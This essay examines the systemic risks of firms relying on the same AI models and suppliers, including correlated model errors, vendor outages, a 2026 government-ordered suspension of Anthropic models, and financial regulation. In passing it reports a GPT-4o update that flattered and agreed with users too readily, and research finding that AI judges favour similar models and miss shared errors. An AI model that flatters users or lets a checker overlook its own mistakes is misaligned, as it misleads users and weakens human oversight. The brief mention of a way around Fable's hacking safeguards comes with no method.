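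The method of adaptation also mattered. Models made by adding only a simple final layer to an unchanged CLIP had more overlap in their failures than models made by retraining all of CLIP. The researchers found the same with RoBERTa, a language model, on four collections of text that included film reviews and hate speech. But a method that left 99.92 percent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as full retraining, so how much of a model products share is a poor guide to how often they fail together.

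These experiments are only a rough guide to today's products. The models were small by current standards, and identifying earrings is a different task from identifying necklaces, whereas three employers using the same vendor need nearly the same task done. Still, the experiments show that sharing a foundation model doesn't necessarily make failures more alike. It may even make them less alike than if everyone trained on the same small dataset.

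### Models from different companies

A company that wants independent errors could choose models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this would help by comparing more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree 33 percent of the time.

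Models from the same company, or with the same design, had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. Knight and Leveson found something similar in programs written by students, though unlike those programs, models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. As models became more capable, their mistakes overlapped more, even after accounting for the overlap expected from their accuracy. A model acting as a judge also gave higher marks to models that resembled it. This is a problem for companies that use one model to check another, because the checker may miss errors it would have made itself.

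Both studies are from 2025, and the models they tested are well behind the current ones. If the trend has continued, buying from several developers gives less protection than it appears to. Suppose the three employers use three different models, the second wrongly rejects half of the people the first wrongly rejected, and the third wrongly rejects half of the people the first two both wrongly rejected. Then 5 percent of qualified applicants are rejected by all three employers. That is much better than 20 percent, but more than six times what it would be if the models' errors were independent.

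The failures in all these cases are correlated, but none causes another, so they are not cascade failures as Geer and colleagues used the term. A cascade could arise where one system's output is another's input, because a mistake can then pass from one to the next.

### The case for monoculture

Raghavan, who co-wrote the hiring theorem, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine three objections, mainly in the context of hiring. They reject the objections about exclusion and agency, but find the one about information stronger.

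The exclusion objection is that a shared algorithm locks the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers rank people. If every firm ranks candidates the same way, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the second, and so on until the jobs run out. Just as many people end up without work as when each firm has its own ranking.

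Separate lists also don't guarantee that a good candidate gets hired. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so B isn't hired despite coming second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still isn't hired.

Critics also worry that a single biased algorithm could exclude a whole racial group, whereas many algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this can happen if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. Under other assumptions, using many algorithms carries the same risk or a greater one. They also think discrimination is easier to detect and correct in one algorithm than in many, and they doubt that fairness requires giving everyone some chance of a job, since candidates differ in merit.

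Hedden and Raghavan's reply on exclusion is convincing where the number of places is fixed. It also exposes an assumption in the example of the three employers, which is that each employer accepts everyone its model approves. Under that assumption, independent errors create more successful applicants, but real employers with vacancies left would go further down the list. The reply does not help where nothing limits the number of good outcomes. If several banks use one model to flag fraud, a customer it wrongly flags may be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else gets an account in their place. Hedden and Raghavan agree that their argument does not apply directly to such cases, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

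One version of the objection about agency is that people cannot improve their chances after a rejection if every employer uses the same score. The opposite version is that a single score is too easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that separate systems favour people with the time and money to make many applications. An applicant can also game one firm's algorithm when firms use different ones. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that agency gives no general reason to prefer shared or separate algorithms.

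They take the objection about information more seriously. The hiring theorem shows that many separate judgements together contain more information than one of the same quality. They think the strongest version of the objection concerns exploration. An algorithm that always picks whoever looks best may never correct its underestimate of someone, because it never gives that person a chance. They prove that, if everyone picks whatever looks best so far, groups that learn separately are more likely, over a long enough period, to identify the better of two options than one group that shares all its information. In simulated hiring with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate rankings also beat an ordinary shared one.

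They propose combining the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, and letting everyone use the result. In their simulations, this combined algorithm chose better candidates than separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. They admit that it may be impractical, since someone would have to collect all the separate judgements first. They also point out that large platforms already experiment with uncertain options, and that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm overlooks.

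The correlated errors of language models weaken both sides of this argument. Separate models provide less independent information than the theory assumes, as Hedden and Raghavan themselves say, and averaging them can't remove a mistake they all make. Even if the combined algorithm is more accurate than anything it replaces, everyone who relies on it will still be exposed to the same flaw, which is the danger that worried Perrow.

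### Training models to fail separately

A vendor might instead train several models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when this is possible for simple yes-or-no decisions. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. If an applicant's rejection came from an unlucky run, retraining may correct it. They prove that, for learning methods meeting a certain stability condition, the chance that every model fails the applicant falls exponentially with the number of runs.

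Training more models will not prevent joint failures caused by the data. If a small group of qualified people is missing from the dataset, every model trained on it may reject them, however accurate each model is overall. Cohen and colleagues show that the only general remedy is more data. In the worst case, the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the protection required, so cutting the chance of a joint failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes roughly twice as much data.

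## What are the risks of depending on one AI supplier?

No AI company is as dominant as Microsoft was in 2003. In a survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 78 percent used OpenAI's models in production and 44 percent used Anthropic's (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). OpenAI received about 56 percent of their spending on models. The companies expected its share to fall to 53 percent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 percent each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

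OpenAI's share is above the 50 percent ceiling that Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI sells many models, and only 46 percent of its customers in the survey used the newest one. A flaw found only in that model would not have affected the rest, though an event that shut down OpenAI would have affected every customer. The survey is also limited because a16z invests in OpenAI and the companies were not a random sample, although a separate panel of about 1,000 companies gave similar figures.

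In the same survey, 81 percent of companies were testing or using three or more model families, a share that had risen from 68 percent in less than a year. Probably only part of this is risk diversification. In its previous survey, a16z (2025) found that companies bought several models mainly because different models suited different jobs, and only partly to avoid lock-in. In 2026 OpenAI led in customer support and Anthropic in software development, and a company that uses one supplier for each job has no backup for either.

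If a company splits jobs that depend on one another among several suppliers, it is worse off than with one supplier, like a company that needs all six of Perrow's operating systems. If three suppliers each do one job, and each is down 1 percent of the time independently of the others, at least one job is stopped for about 260 hours a year. With one supplier doing all three jobs, the figure would be about 88 hours.

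Open-weight models offer another kind of protection. Their developers publish the parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can switch that copy off from outside. A company without the hardware can rent it and move the same model to another host if the first one fails. But every copy shares the model's flaws, and users have to install any corrections themselves, as Windows users did. Over a third of the companies in the a16z survey preferred closed models, because of their quality, a shortage of AI staff and, surprisingly, data security. Messer (2026) wrote in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that open models had nearly caught up with closed ones. That overstates their progress a little, since the best open models are still some months behind.

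### One switch for everyone

Microsoft could issue a patch for Windows, but in 2003 it could not make everyone install it. The victims of the Slammer worm that year had left a patch uninstalled for six months. A hosted model runs on computers that the supplier owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the Internet. The supplier can therefore repair a flaw for all its customers at once, but it can also break, change or withdraw the model for all of them.

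In April 2025, OpenAI spread a fault to ChatGPT users and then repaired it, without users having to install anything. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the old version.

Outages can also start outside the supplier. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. For about three hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

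In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

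Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On 30 June, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The models had been unavailable for almost three weeks.

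*The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) presented the suspension as a warning to companies that rely on one supplier. It said the department had ordered Anthropic to cut off every customer in the world, but the order covered only foreign nationals. Its main speaker, Michael Pelosi of Anthropic's competitor Cohere, argued that customers should control the "off switch" themselves. *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at another technology company, claimed that many organisations had lost "a business-critical capability".

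That seems exaggerated. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June, and few companies can have made a three-day-old model essential to their work. They could also fall back on Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The suspension shows how quickly a government can remove a hosted model, but losing one that companies had used for years would probably disrupt their work far more.

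### Does a second supplier help?

Suppose a supplier is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If a company can switch to a second supplier that fails as often but independently, both are down at once for only about 53 minutes a year (0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours). But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a failure at a cloud company that both use, both are down at once for about 9.5 hours a year: 8.8 hours from the shared failures and about 43 minutes when other failures happen to overlap.

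The company still avoids almost 90 percent of its downtime, so the second supplier is worth having if stoppages are expensive. But a third supplier that shares the same cause of failure could prevent at most another 43 minutes of downtime. The company would do better to find a second supplier that doesn't use the same cloud as the first.

AI suppliers under the same government can be disrupted together, just as suppliers on the same cloud can. Anthropic wrote that the government would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models if it applied the same standard to the whole industry. A German bank that replaced one American supplier with another would still be exposed to US export controls.

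The calculation also assumes that the second supplier can take on the extra work. If a supplier with half the market fails, its customers may all turn to its competitors at once. The competitors may not have enough computers to serve them, and the outage could then cascade. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* (2025), from its forum on AI in finance, list capacity limits among five key risks, along with supplier concentration and disruption from model updates.

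A second supplier is less useful when a model keeps running but gives bad answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen made this point in *The AI resilience challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. Cueto (2026) explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that the researchers distinguish concentration, where many organisations rely on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or decision logic. A company could find concentration by tracing its suppliers and their suppliers, but even a complete list might not reveal correlation.

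They sort AI risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread:

- limited, understandable losses, which existing insurance can in principle cover;
- risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once;
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable;
- systemic risks whose size and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance.

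A long outage at a large supplier would probably belong in the second zone, and a mistake that many hiring models share in the third. The researchers suggest that governments and insurers may have to share the cost of especially large systemic losses, as some already do for terrorism and natural catastrophes.

The study rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It is a useful account of what worries insurers, but it doesn't show that the worry is justified. Zurich has an interest in the subject because it sells insurance and would lose heavily if many customers claimed at once. It also has a joint AI laboratory with the University of St. Gallen. Zurich Insurance Group (2025) named Karolin Frankenberger,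 the St. Gallen professor who commented on the study for the press, as one of the laboratory's sponsors.

The researchers suggest warning signs that AI risks are becoming uninsurable, including higher premiums, lower limits on cover and more exclusions. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that insurers such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions, so at least that sign had not clearly appeared.

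### What financial regulators have said

Financial regulators have warned about dependence on a few AI suppliers since at least 2024. Investment Executive's *As AI takes off, regulators struggle to keep up* quotes an October 2025 statement of this concern by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries. The board said generative AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models, which makes users vulnerable if there are few alternatives. It also found this dependence particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems keep changing, so regulators may not know how many banks would lose the same model at once.

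Britain's Treasury can designate companies as "critical third parties", which lets financial regulators supervise the services they provide to the financial system. In April 2026 it had not yet designated any. Meg Hillier, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the Treasury, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

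The first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), they cover the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulators can therefore examine the cloud companies whose failure might take down two AI suppliers at once, but the designations do not cover the developers of many of the models that run on those clouds.

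That may change, since the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee counts developers of frontier models among the outside suppliers that matter to the financial system. According to the trade body UK Finance, the committee is concerned that a "precautionary shutdown of a shared service" could disrupt many firms at once, which is close to what happened with Fable. In June, members of the Bank's AI forum reported that alternatives were limited for both models and computing power (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). This is fairly weak evidence, because they relied partly on a survey of their own professional contacts. In a letter published in August, the Financial Stability Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, called on financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

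### Bundling and the cost of leaving

Perrow thought Microsoft could neglect security because customers used whatever came with Windows and found it hard to switch. AI companies bundle their products too. Google has built its Gemini assistant into the Chrome browser, and Microsoft has built Copilot into its office software. In the a16z survey, Microsoft 365 Copilot led the market for workplace chat, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot led in coding. For AI products in general, 65 percent of companies preferred an established supplier when they had the choice, partly because its products fitted the systems they already used.

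A company that depends on Copilot doesn't necessarily depend on one model. Microsoft has offered Anthropic's models in Copilot alongside OpenAI's since September 2025. The design is modular in this respect, because Microsoft can replace the model without replacing the product. Customers may be more locked in to Microsoft than to OpenAI.

Messer expects the main lock-in to come from the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. He compares it to Oracle's databases, which ran SQL, a public standard. But Oracle also offered its own language, PL/SQL, and customers spent years writing business rules in it. Those who wanted to leave had to rewrite all of that code. Messer has business interests in AI, but the comparison is good. A company that builds agents with one supplier's private tools could face the same problem.

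Wang and colleagues write that switching costs are rising, though they give no figure. But they also found that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own examples, and towards written instructions. A company usually can't take a fine-tuned version of a closed model to another supplier, but it can take its instructions and test them again. Moving instructions is probably easier than leaving Microsoft Office was in 2003. Anthropic's rapid growth in 2025 also suggests that customers could still switch, or at least add a supplier.

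Suppliers of hosted models also have a stronger reason to prevent outages than Microsoft had to prevent worms. Many charge by use, so they lose income while the service is down, whereas Microsoft had already sold its customers their copies of Windows. Customers may not reward reliability when they choose a supplier, however. Wang and colleagues attribute Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models and do not mention outages. Charging by use also gives a supplier no such reason to prevent wrong answers, because it is paid for those too.

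### The Windows remedies applied to AI

The ceiling on market share, one of the main remedies proposed for Windows, has no obvious counterpart in AI law. A 50 percent limit would force the companies in the a16z survey to move about a ninth of their OpenAI spending to other suppliers, often for models they had judged worse or more expensive for the job. It would do little against outages if the new suppliers used the same cloud. Regulators could instead require each bank to show that no critical task depends on a single supplier. The bank would then pay for a second supplier only where a stoppage would do serious harm.

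Open interfaces have made more progress. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to make switching providers easier and probably covers many hosted AI services. Suppliers bear the engineering cost of open interfaces and lose some freedom to add their own features. A flaw in a common protocol could also affect products from every supplier that uses it.

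Perrow wanted governments to use their purchases to create a market for secure software. The closest counterpart may be DORA, an EU law on the resilience of financial firms, although it applies to purchases by banks, not governments. It requires banks to plan how they would leave the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Governments could set the same condition for their own AI contracts and ask for a demonstration that the switch works. They would have to pay to connect a second model and to test the switch repeatedly, because both models will keep changing.

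Europe has extended liability for software, but mostly for harms other than the business losses an outage causes. A revised EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and some loss of personal data. A company that loses a day's sales because its supplier is down would still have to rely on its contract. Wider liability would give suppliers more reason to prevent outages, but they would probably raise prices to cover the cost, as Perrow expected software companies to do.

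Some incident reporting is already compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and DORA requires financial firms to report major technology failures. A short outage at an AI supplier may not meet either law's threshold, even if it affects thousands of companies. Lowering the thresholds would add paperwork, and detailed public reports could help attackers. But reporting is probably the cheapest of the five remedies, and it would supply some of the data the Financial Stability Board lacks.

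### The case for fewer suppliers

Layton argues that a large security company can protect its customers better than a small one, and this probably applies to AI suppliers too. Anthropic says that governments, outside organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch. The governments could not repeat that for fifty smaller companies. Supervisors would also find it easier to examine three or four suppliers thoroughly than fifty.

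The power to withdraw a model from everyone at once is also a safety measure. If Fable had been as dangerous as the government apparently feared, Anthropic's ability to disable it everywhere would have been very valuable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts. That would make a mistaken shutdown less likely, though customers would still need a way to keep working during a justified one.
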